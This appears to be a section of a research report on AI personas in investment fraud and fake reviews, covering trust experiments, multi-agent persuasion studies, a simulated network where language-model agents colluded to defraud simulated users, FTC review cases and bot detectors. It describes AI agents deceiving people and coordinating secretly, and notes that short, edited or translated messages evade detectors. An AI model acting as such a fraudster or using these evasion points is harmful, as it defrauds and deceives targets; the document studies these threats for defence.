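In the worked example, using AI for the conversation saves an operation $95 per target. The operation would gain just as much if better conversation raised the share of targets who pay by 2.7 percentage points, for instance from 5.2 to 7.9 percent. So it matters whether people trust AI personas more than human-run ones, and whether several personas who agree are more persuasive than one. Researchers have tested both, but none of the experiments described here asked participants for money.

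### A week with one human and one AI partner

Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real fraud, alongside their interviews with scam-compound insiders. They recruited volunteers from one university's community and affiliated networks, describing the experiment as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system that relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation. The volunteers thought both were human.

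Both partners used invented biographies and tried to build a platonic friendship by following a seven-day plan that the researchers based on scammers' manuals. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for a fraudster sending a victim to a fake trading platform.

The 22 people who finished then filled in standard questionnaires about trust. Overall, they trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007). If people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and for how connected people felt. The AI partner also scored higher on reliability and on a scale for trust in online communication, but those gaps could be due to chance.

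Ten participants (46 percent) installed the AI partner's app, and four (18 percent) installed the human partner's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them did, it gives 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful.

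Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI partner rather than the human. One said that talking to the AI was "almost addictive". The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs and may have had less time or enthusiasm for the conversations. A scam worker with dozens of targets has the same problem, so the AI partner's constant attention could be a real advantage in a fraud.

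Workers in scam compounds, however, have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that their staff probably performed worse than real scammers would. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI persona can win trust than that it outperforms an experienced fraudster.

The participants weren't typical targets either. Most had university degrees, and Gressel and colleagues think they were probably more familiar with digital technology than the people scammers usually approach. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew because they lacked the time or interest. Real fraudsters also lose people who get bored, and they can't require the others to chat for 15 minutes a day. The results are therefore little evidence of whether an AI persona could hold a stranger's attention in the first few days, or keep a story consistent for four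 months.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending someone $5,000, so the 46 percent figure doesn't show what share of targets would pay. And each AI persona worked alone, with no others to vouch for it.

A larger experiment found no advantage for AI. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people read arguments or chatted on Telegram about controversial policies, all in Hebrew. Their opinions changed by similar amounts whether the arguments came from a person or a language model. Perhaps the results differ because AI's advantage comes from days of patient attention, which matters less in a discussion of policy, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

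### Whether people notice that a partner is AI

In Gressel and colleagues' study, some participants briefly suspected that their AI partner was not human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them dismissed the idea, even when the AI made obvious mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name.

At the end, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people who know they were deceived tend to reinterpret oddities they had explained away. The question was also much easier by then, because participants only had to choose between two partners. Since only two participants failed to identify the AI, at least eight of the ten who had installed its app must have identified it. They had apparently seen enough to recognise the AI once told to look for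 it, which suggests that a timely warning could help.

People are worse at telling AI from humans when they have only a few minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73 percent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time, about as often as the person. They picked GPT-4o, the baseline, only 21 percent of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

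*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that such results show only that developers can optimise AI to pass a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well. It also argues that freer conversation would expose more of the AI's weaknesses. A fraud that lasts for months gives the target far more material to judge. But Jones and Bergen's participants knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to find it, while a target usually has no reason to look for one.

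*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) is more relevant to staged groups because it asked participants to tell human group discussions from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy depended on which model had written the AI version. Discussion length made no significant difference (p = 0.36), although a closer breakdown showed that very short discussions may have been harder to judge.

Participants in that experiment judged finished discussions, much like a target who reads a WhatsApp group without posting. A target who posts can ask an awkward question and see how the others react. Even a target who correctly concludes that people wrote the messages would not be safe, because the same workers could be playing all the members.

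### Whether several AI agents persuade more than one

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether several personas are more persuasive than one. Participants discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. Each participant chatted with one, three or five language-model agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one question and opposed it on the other.

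Every version used the same arguments, made either by a single agent or by three or five agents taking turns, so any difference in persuasion should come from the number of agents. About 30 people took part in each version.

When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved opinions towards their view by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. Participants who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted because a unanimous group of five felt too pushy.

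This loosely resembles Asch's finding that a majority of three had nearly the full effect, but the evidence is thin. Three agents had an advantage when the topic was video games but not when it was self-driving cars. The two significant comparisons of opinion change have p-values that work out to about 0.02 and 0.03, and neither would pass a strict correction for the four comparisons made. The conversations took only about 24 minutes in total, while a staged group may work on a target for months.

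The pressure participants felt to agree rose from about 3 on a seven-point scale with one agent to 3.8 with five. One person in the five-agent group said it was "kinda like mean girls but with AI". However, participants did not rate a larger group as a significantly better source of information.

That makes sense because Song and colleagues told participants that the agents were AI. Participants could reasonably assume that all five agents ran on the same system and give their agreement no extra weight, whereas the targets of a staged group think its members are separate people. The experiment therefore probably understates how much undisclosed AI personas could influence people's beliefs, but it gives no way to estimate by how much.

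Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested how agreement among AI agents affected 127 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chatted with three agents over four rounds. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two supported the participant and one disagreed. In a third, the two supportive agents switched sides one after the other. Participants discussed a matter of preference, such as whether customers must always tip, and a factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family.

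On factual claims, participants changed their answers most when all three agents opposed them. In the last two rounds, these changes were about 0.7 standard deviations larger than when only one agent opposed them. On matters of preference, the three versions had similar effects. If the result carries over to fraud, a cast of fake personas might have more influence over whether someone believes a platform is genuine than over whether they like the idea of investing.

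But this measure counts all movement, including movement away from the agents. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, they found no reliable differences between the three versions on either kind of question. They also didn't test a version with just one agent, so the experiment can't show that three are more persuasive than one.

In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee describe how participants interpreted the agents' behavior. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view. Some became more confident as the agents gradually came to agree, while others grew suspicious of agents that switched sides without explanation. The similar structure and tone that Check Point noticed in the OPCOPRO group might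 therefore have put some targets off.

A staged group also contains personas who pretend to be in the target's position. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a similar setup on 480 people in Japan. An AI agent tried to persuade each participant to eat more regularly or healthily. In three of the four versions, a second agent listened alongside the participant and raised doubts at first, then either was persuaded halfway through or remained unconvinced.

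The listener who changed their mind had the most effect after a short friendly chat with the participant. In that version, attitudes improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than when an equally friendly listener stayed unconvinced. Most of that gap arose because the unconvinced listener made attitudes worse. Compared with having no second listener, the friendly listener who changed their mind improved attitudes by only about 0.27 points, which was not significant. Without the chat, attitudes were about 0.16 points worse with the listener who changed their mind than with no second listener, which was also not significant.

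So this experiment is better evidence for keeping sceptics out of a group than for adding a supporter. It also suggests that a supporter's relationship with the target matters, which might explain why some OPCOPRO members wrote to targets privately. Before the chat, though, participants had practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument. That probably made them notice the listener's change of mind more than they would in an ordinary conversation.

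The share of AI agents in a group may matter as well as their number. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents repeatedly played a game in which they described things to each other and could settle on shared expressions. People were initially reluctant to adopt wording that seemed AI-generated, but conformity increasingly overcame this reluctance as the agents' wording got closer to the group's norm. When agents made up a large share of the group, it settled on their expressions. A group staged for fraud also consists largely of agents, but people in the game, unlike the target of a fraud, risked nothing by going along with them.

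Researchers have also used undisclosed AI personas outside the laboratory, on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Over four months, 34 personas posted more than 1,500 comments, with replies tailored to what users' posting histories suggested about their age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The experiment caused an ethical controversy after the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in the comments but does not measure whether several personas who agreed changed more minds than one.

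These experiments provide little evidence about older people, who often have the most savings. Gressel and colleagues suspect that more vulnerable groups would be easier for AI to deceive than their own participants were. Song and colleagues, however, studied group influence and found that among the 32 people who faced three agents, each additional ten years of age went with a shift about 0.26 points smaller on the video games question. With so few people, this result could easily fail to hold in a larger sample.

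Factors other than age could also matter. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information or access), reports that some people are more susceptible than others. It lists overconfidence and curiosity among the possible reasons.

### A simulated platform with colluding fraudsters

Researchers can't ethically let a group of AI personas steal from people, so some have replaced the victims with software. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed simulation of a coordinated fraud, set in a small social network where every user was a language model. The standard version had 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters.

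The fraudsters started with posts drawn from 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments, jobs and charities. A recommendation system showed users posts based on their interests, how recent each post was and how many followers its author had. Users could like, repost, comment and send private messages. The fraudsters could also talk secretly among themselves. The researchers told them to get as many users as possible to transfer money, but left the strategy to them.

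Ren and colleagues measured the share of ordinary users who lost money and the share of private conversations between fraudsters and users that ended in fraud. Qwen-2.5-32B played the ordinary users in all of these runs.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 17% | 76.5% |
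| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |

Claude 4 Sonnet was the most successful in private conversation, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many users. DeepSeek-R1 was far more active in public, with 396 posts and 1,548 comments, compared with GPT-4o's 204 posts and 193 comments. The comments kept DeepSeek-R1's fraudulent posts near the top of other users' feeds. As with the political campaigns, reaching people was a separate problem from persuading them.

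To test the effect of teamwork, the researchers prevented the DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters from sharing information and planning in private. The share of users defrauded fell from 41 to 17 percent, and the success rate in private conversations fell from 60 to 35 percent. When the fraudsters could coordinate, about 15 percent of their posts received a supportive comment from at least one accomplice, and 41 percent of users received private messages from two or more fraudsters. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 9 and 6 percent.

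This is the strongest result in favour of coordinated personas, but there were ten fraudsters with or without coordination, so the comparison shows the effect of planning rather than of adding more personas. Coordination may also have helped the fraudsters choose better targets, which would raise their income without making any one target more likely to believe them.

Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the network, using DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster. Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12 percent), 15 of 200 (7.5 percent) and 7 of 500 (1.4 percent). When both groups were increased tenfold, to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, the fraud spread more slowly at first but eventually reached a similar share of users, 16.5 percent compared with 18 percent in the small network.

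None of these versions resembles a staged investment group, where personas make up most of the members. Fraudsters made up at most 9 percent of the simulated network, and the simulated users could always see posts from people outside the conspiracy.

That difference also affects the countermeasures, which the researchers tested against several models. The results for DeepSeek-V3 were:

| Countermeasure | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
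|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| An AI monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All ordinary users warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

Warning labels had little clear effect. The rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, but this may be mostly chance, because the same setup without any countermeasure gave rates of 11, 12 and 15 percent in different parts of the paper. The monitor did much better, catching about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banning no ordinary users. Warnings between users worked nearly as well when only half of the users took part.

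Both successful measures would be harder to use against a staged group. The monitor judged accounts by their public posts and comments, but the members of a private WhatsApp group may never post publicly. The warnings spread because most users were genuine and could reach one another, which isn't the case in a staged group.

### Why simulated victims cannot stand in for people

The fraud rates in the simulation depend heavily on which model plays the victims. With DeepSeek-V3 running the same fraud each time, 11 percent of users lost money when Qwen-2.5-32B played them, 4 percent when a larger version of Qwen did, and 1 percent when DeepSeek-V3 itself did. The simulation can't show which of these rates, if any, is close to the rate among real people.

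The same problem affects the finding that longer conversations were more dangerous. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from about 11 percent after five rounds of messages to 60 percent after 40. This fits the idea that fraudsters need time to build trust. It could also mean that the model playing the victim became worse at recognising fraud as the conversation grew longer, in which case the result would not be evidence about people.

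In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with real ones. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. They then had six language models predict how each person would respond, based on that person's starting view, age, personality and other characteristics.

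The models' stated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The models tended to give neutral answers and could not predict which comments people would find convincing. When Pohl and colleagues withheld the starting views, the models did not produce realistic ones. Information about demographics and personality, the kind Ren and colleagues used to vary their simulated users, did not consistently help.

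These errors matter especially for fraud, because an operation can make money even if only a few percent of targets pay. A simulation of moderate users who often change their minds slightly could miss both the large majority who ignore the offer and the few who send their savings. Pohl and colleagues tested opinions on public issues, so the errors may be larger or smaller for investment decisions.

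Simulated users may also be too similar to each other. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines how researchers validate such simulations, lists a comparison of models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. According to the comparison's title, models can "misportray and flatten identity groups".

A simulated user also has no savings, bank or family. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), another study in which models played both scammer and target, acknowledges that real people have emotional reactions and can act outside the chat. They might phone a daughter or search for the company's name. The experiments by Squire and by Satyam and colleagues have the same weakness.

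Simulations are better evidence about the fraudsters' side, because a real operation could use the same models. Ren and colleagues gave their agents a common goal but no detailed plan, and the agents still supported one another in public and pursued the same users in private. However, most of the models repeated steps, failed to stop when they should have, or drifted away from the task. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

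## Fake product reviews and written testimonials

Product reviews give better evidence than the experiments with AI personas of how false approval affects spending, because the customers use their own money. The reviews and sales ranks are public, and researchers have watched sellers recruit people to write fake reviews.

### The market before language models

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon appeared. Most of the reviewers interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) had entered the business through targeted Facebook advertisements, and they belonged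 to an average of six groups.

The reviewer bought the product on Amazon, left a five-star review, and got the money back from the seller through PayPal. Because the purchase was real, Amazon labelled the review a "verified purchase". Sellers accepted only Americans whose accounts already had a history of reviews. About 15 percent of products also came with a cash bonus, which averaged $6.24.

He et al. followed roughly 1,500 of these products. Few were new or had bad ratings. They averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them, and half already had at least 45 reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which uses data from the same groups, reports that sellers bought only positive reviews. Buying negative reviews of a competitor's product would have meant paying its full price.

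The cost of one fake review to the seller is

cost = P(1 − g + s + y + c) + b

where P is the product's price, g is the share of the price left after production costs, s is sales tax (6.56 percent on average), y is PayPal's fee (2.9 percent), c is Amazon's commission (usually 8 or 15 percent) and b is any cash bonus. Each additional genuine sale earns P(g − c), so without a bonus the seller breaks even if the review brings in

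(1 − g + s + y + c)/(g − c)

extra sales. Suppose a product sells for $25, costs $15 to make and pays Amazon 8 percent. One review then costs the seller about $19.40 and has to produce 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.40 and has to produce 8.1. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price. The formula leaves out the risk that Amazon will ban the seller.

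### What the reviews did to sales

After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, their products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to about 4.5 stars at its peak, and the number of reviews nearly doubled from about six a week. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but the paid reviewers' own purchases could account for all four extra units. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

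He and his colleagues got a better estimate because Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. As a result, 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then got little or no increase in reviews. The researchers compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers recruited at other times. Paid reviewers presumably bought products in both groups, so the comparison should remove most of the effect of their purchases.

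The products that kept their fake reviews sold better than those that lost them. He et al. report that these products' sales rank, where 1 is the best-selling product, fell by 45.5 percent relative to the others. This seems to be a conversion error, since their coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a fall of about 31 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 14 to 45 percent). The purge also came in the month when the pandemic began to disrupt American shopping, which may have affected the 74 products differently. But the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, so the pandemic is probably not the main explanation.

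Sales and ratings fell once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and only the products' better position in search results persisted, for at least two months. The share of one-star reviews rose, most of all for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after their sellers stopped, more than 20 percent of these products' ratings were one-star. From this, He and colleagues conclude that most of these sellers were deceiving customers about poor products, rather than helping good new products get noticed.

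Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on these products, but the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The removal totals that platforms publish don't show this delay, how many fakes the platforms miss, or how many honest reviews they delete by mistake. A rising total could mean that there are more fakes, that detection has improved, or both.

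### How much of the cost AI removes

In the $25 example, the seller spends $15 on the product and about $4.40 on tax and fees. The free product pays the reviewer for making the purchase, using an established account and writing the review. If AI did the writing, the seller might be able to drop the cash bonus. This would cut the cost of a review with an average bonus by 24 percent, from $25.60 to about $19.40, but 85 percent of products offered no bonus. The writing was never much work, since the average Amazon review in one large sample was about 30 words long.

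AI could save sellers more money if it let them post reviews from accounts they control instead of recruiting reviewers. A seller who bought its own product would keep it, and in the example would lose only about $3.60 in tax and commission, plus delivery and the cost of the account. The accounts would still need purchase histories that looked genuine and American. Amazon's 2020 purge also hit particular reviewers heavily, so an account that posted many reviews would be at risk even if the reviews were well written.

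Writing accounts for nearly the whole cost of a fake review only where nobody checks who the reviewer is, as on a company's own website. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that employees of the supplement company TruHeight had written several thousand five-star reviews that appeared on its website until at least November 2024. At three minutes each and $20 an hour, 3,000 reviews would have taken 150 hours and cost about $3,000. A language model could have saved nearly all of that, but $3,000 is very little for a company that charged $25 to $45 a bottle.

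### How many reviews are AI-written

The scale of product review fraud is unknown, according to *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a 2023 study for the British government, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites were probably fake. That figure includes fakes written by people, so it does not show how many were written by AI.

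An estimate of AI's share has to come from a detector, and small errors in the detector can change the answer a lot. If a detector flags a share x of all reviews, catches a share h of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the true share of AI-written reviews is

(x − e)/(h − e)

Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of all reviews and catches 80 percent of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of human reviews, the true share of AI-written reviews is 5.1 percent. If it wrongly flags 3 percent, the true share is 2.6 percent, and if it wrongly flags 5 percent, there may be no AI-written reviews. A detector's error rate on long articles is not much help here, because detection is generally harder with short texts.

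Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many reviews are fake, because honest customers use ChatGPT to translate or tidy up their reviews, and TruHeight's employees could write false ones without it. The share of AI-written reviews could therefore rise without any increase in fraud.

### Whether readers can tell

Meng and colleagues showed 300 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products and asked which were real. They had taken 25 from Amazon and generated the other 25 with OpenAI's o1 model, which they instructed to vary the length and include slang and a realistic number of spelling mistakes. The participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models given the same task did no better, and some did worse.

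The human participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to be fooled by fake negative ones, while the models tended to accept reviews as real. The participants' suspicion would give some protection against ordinary review fraud, in which sellers buy positive reviews.

Some of the "real" reviews may have been fake, since Meng and colleagues sampled them from Amazon without knowing whether anyone had paid for them. But this can't explain the result, because even if one in ten of the 25 were fake, a perfect judge would still have scored 95 percent.

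A more serious limitation is that the experiment included no deliberately fake reviews written by people. It shows that readers can't recognise AI-written reviews, but not that these are more convincing than the fake reviews sellers were already buying. The Amazon shoppers in 2020 had no reliable way to recognise paid reviews either, because they were written by people who had bought the products. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to automated fraud unless they can verify purchases. Verification makes fakes more expensive, but 98 percent of the reviews Amazon deleted in He and colleagues' sample came from verified purchases.

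### The American rule on fake reviews

Since 21 October 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited fake reviews and testimonials. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices. Nobody may write, buy, sell or spread reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what they experienced. A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, hide that a reviewer works for it, or present a review site it controls as independent. It may not use groundless legal threats to suppress bad reviews, or claim to show every review while withholding low-rated ones. The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers and views. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

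The first ban covers AI-generated reviews if the reviewer or the experience is fake. A customer who asks a chatbot to describe a blender they own does not seem to break it.

By the end of 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The FTC accused the company, Growth Cave, of making false earnings claims and using testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name publicly.

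The TruHeight case followed in April 2026. It is the closest of these cases to a staged group, because the FTC also alleges that bots ran fake Facebook and Instagram profiles and posted software-generated comments on the company's pages. In its complaint, the FTC alleges that TruHeight bought more than 150 such profiles, according to Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not*. The FTC does not specify whether the software was a language model. If each of 3,000 fake reviews counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $159 million. The FTC's final order set a $4 million judgment, of which the company and its owners have to pay $750,000. The rest was suspended because they could not pay it.

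In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. The company allegedly created thousands of online listings for nonexistent local repair businesses and gave them fake five-star reviews, partly to dilute real customers' one-star reviews, according to the FTC. The owner, employees and relatives wrote some of the reviews, and the company bought others and used photographs of real people to make the reviews look genuine, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ continue focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The company had operated under invented names since at least 2018, years before ChatGPT was released.

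In November 2026, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, the largest payment so far in a case involving reviews. But the FTC's allegations also covered shipping times and the origin of Shein's cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*), so the sum is a poor guide to what fake reviews cost a company. Shein did not admit liability.

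### The Rytr case

The FTC has also tried to act against a company that supplied the text. Rytr sold AI writing tools, one of which generated reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, before the new rule took effect, the FTC accused the company of deception and unfairness under the older FTC Act. That December, Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

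The FTC mainly argued that the tool turned very little input into specific reviews containing facts the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted one would almost certainly be posting something false. One user generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Writing that many by hand, at three minutes each, would take about two years of full-time work. The FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, as Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts.

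Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, they thought it wrong to hold the company liable for supplying others with the means to deceive, because the FTC had not alleged that any review written by Rytr had ever appeared online.

Ferguson later became chairman, and in July 2025 the White House told the FTC to reconsider past orders that placed an undue burden on AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order on its own initiative. It found that the alleged conduct did not break the law, and objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). It also found that the order had not benefited consumers (Inside Privacy, *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*).

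The dissenters were right that the original case lacked important evidence. The FTC could presumably have looked for some of the 83,000 reviews online, and finding them would have greatly strengthened its argument. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for one customer to generate that many, and a supplier that can see such use could limit it without withdrawing the tool.

Banning one specialised tool and then lifting the ban probably had little effect on the supply of fake reviews, because general-purpose chatbots can write them just as easily. Anyone who posts them is still liable under the 2024 rule. DLA Piper doubts that the FTC will reverse many other AI cases, because Rytr is the only one that Ferguson voted against.

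### What carries over to staged groups

The Amazon study measured real purchases and is good evidence that false approval can make people spend more. But the median product cost only $24, and Amazon delivered something to everyone who paid, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how many targets a staged group would persuade.

Having many fake reviewers is useful on a review page for reasons that don't apply in a group chat. Reviews probably affect where a product appears in search results, and fake reviews also have to outweigh those from dissatisfied customers. A business with a single one-star review needs seven five-star reviews to reach an average of 4.5 stars, and a business with 100 one-star reviews needs 700. The administrator of a staged group can remove dissatisfied members, so a cast of 90 fake personas doesn't need to grow as victims start to complain.

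Fake investors are also cheaper than fake Amazon customers, because nobody in a WhatsApp group has to prove that they bought anything. In the earlier worked example, a persona's account cost $5, about a quarter of the price of one paid review.

The readers who failed to recognise AI-written reviews would probably also fail to recognise AI-written versions of the shortest messages in a group, such as "Made 12% today, thank you Professor!" These messages are no longer than a review and require no more knowledge of the reader. It is much harder for AI writing to go unrecognised through months of conversation with an individual target.

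The ban on false testimonials also seems to cover fake posts about trading profits, but fines mainly deter businesses that intend to keep operating under their own names. TruHeight, for example, had two known owners who could pay $750,000, while the executive named on Cryptoaiml's paperwork apparently did not exist.

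## Detecting that a crowd is false

Readers seldom recognise AI-written messages, so platforms and investigators need other ways to find a staged group. They can examine single messages, follow a conversation, or compare the accounts in it. Examining single messages is the easiest method but reveals the least about whether a group is fraudulent.

### What a single message reveals

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Many detectors of AI-written text therefore run a message through a language model to measure how predictable the message's words are. People tend to choose less predictable words, so very predictable text is more likely to have come from AI. Other detectors are trained on thousands of examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart.

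In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues gave both kinds of detector a difficult test. They had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, replying where those users had replied in the same discussions. They also tested the detectors on real AI-run Twitter accounts from an older collection.

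The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random AI-written message as more suspicious than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the AUC for whole accounts, each rated by the average score of its messages.

| Detector | Imitations under 50 characters | Imitations over 150 characters | Real bots, single messages | Real bots, whole accounts |
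|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures predictability (FastDetectGPT) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Trained on rephrased posts | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Trained on the imitations | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Short messages are harder because they contain few words to measure. "Made 12% today, thank you Professor!" has 36 characters, so much of a staged group's chatter would fall in the first column. Editing and translation should also weaken the pattern. A worker who changes a few words of a model's reply makes it less predictable, and translation replaces all the original words. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test editing or translation, but they found that imitations were harder to detect when the model was larger or had seen more of the user's earlier conversations.

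Detectors also lose accuracy on text unlike their training examples. The best one scored 0.97 on the imitations overall but only 0.71 on single messages from the real bots. Judging whole accounts instead of single messages recovered most of the loss, and another version of the detector reached about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. A persona who posts in a group for four months would supply far more. However, these bots were unusually easy to find because the researchers who collected them had looked for accounts that openly revealed they were AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that today's bots may be much harder to detect.

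*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate detector with the same problem. It combines AI-text scores with each account's profile and the order in which the account posted, reposted and replied. Automated accounts often follow more regular patterns than people do. The detector classified 98.46 and 97.50 percent of accounts correctly in two datasets, but one was the same collection of self-revealing bots and the other came from a simulation.

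As with product reviews, AI writing is not in itself a sign of fraud. If a fraudster and an honest member use the same translation tool, the text alone may give no reason to suspect one more than the other.

### Why most alarms can be false

Staged groups are probably a small share of all group chats, which makes even a good detector's warnings unreliable. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 groups are staged, and a detector finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of honest groups. It flags 900 of the 1,000 staged groups and 1,980 of the 99,000 honest ones, so only about 31 percent of its flags are right.

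The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision, and the share of staged groups that it finds is its recall. If p is the share of groups that are staged, h the recall and e the share of honest groups flagged by mistake, then

precision = ph / [ph + (1 − p)e]

With recall held at 90 percent, precision depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Staged groups | Honest groups flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
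|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 10% | 2% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

The detector in the first row classifies 97.9 percent of all groups correctly, about as well as TRACE-Bot classified accounts. A program that called every group honest would be right 99 percent of the time but find no fraud. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a detector's usefulness to a platform.

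A second check would raise precision to 95 percent if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, since 810 staged groups and about 40 honest ones would fail both checks. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an honest club whose members all repeat one analyst's opinions.

General-purpose language models have performed worse than specialised detectors. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta et al. (2026) gave models a few examples and asked them to identify bots in three datasets. Precision ranged from 58 to 74 percent and recall from 46 to 62 percent. The datasets date from 2011 to 2020, before bots used models like ChatGPT, so better bot writing cannot explain these mistakes.

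### Following the whole conversation

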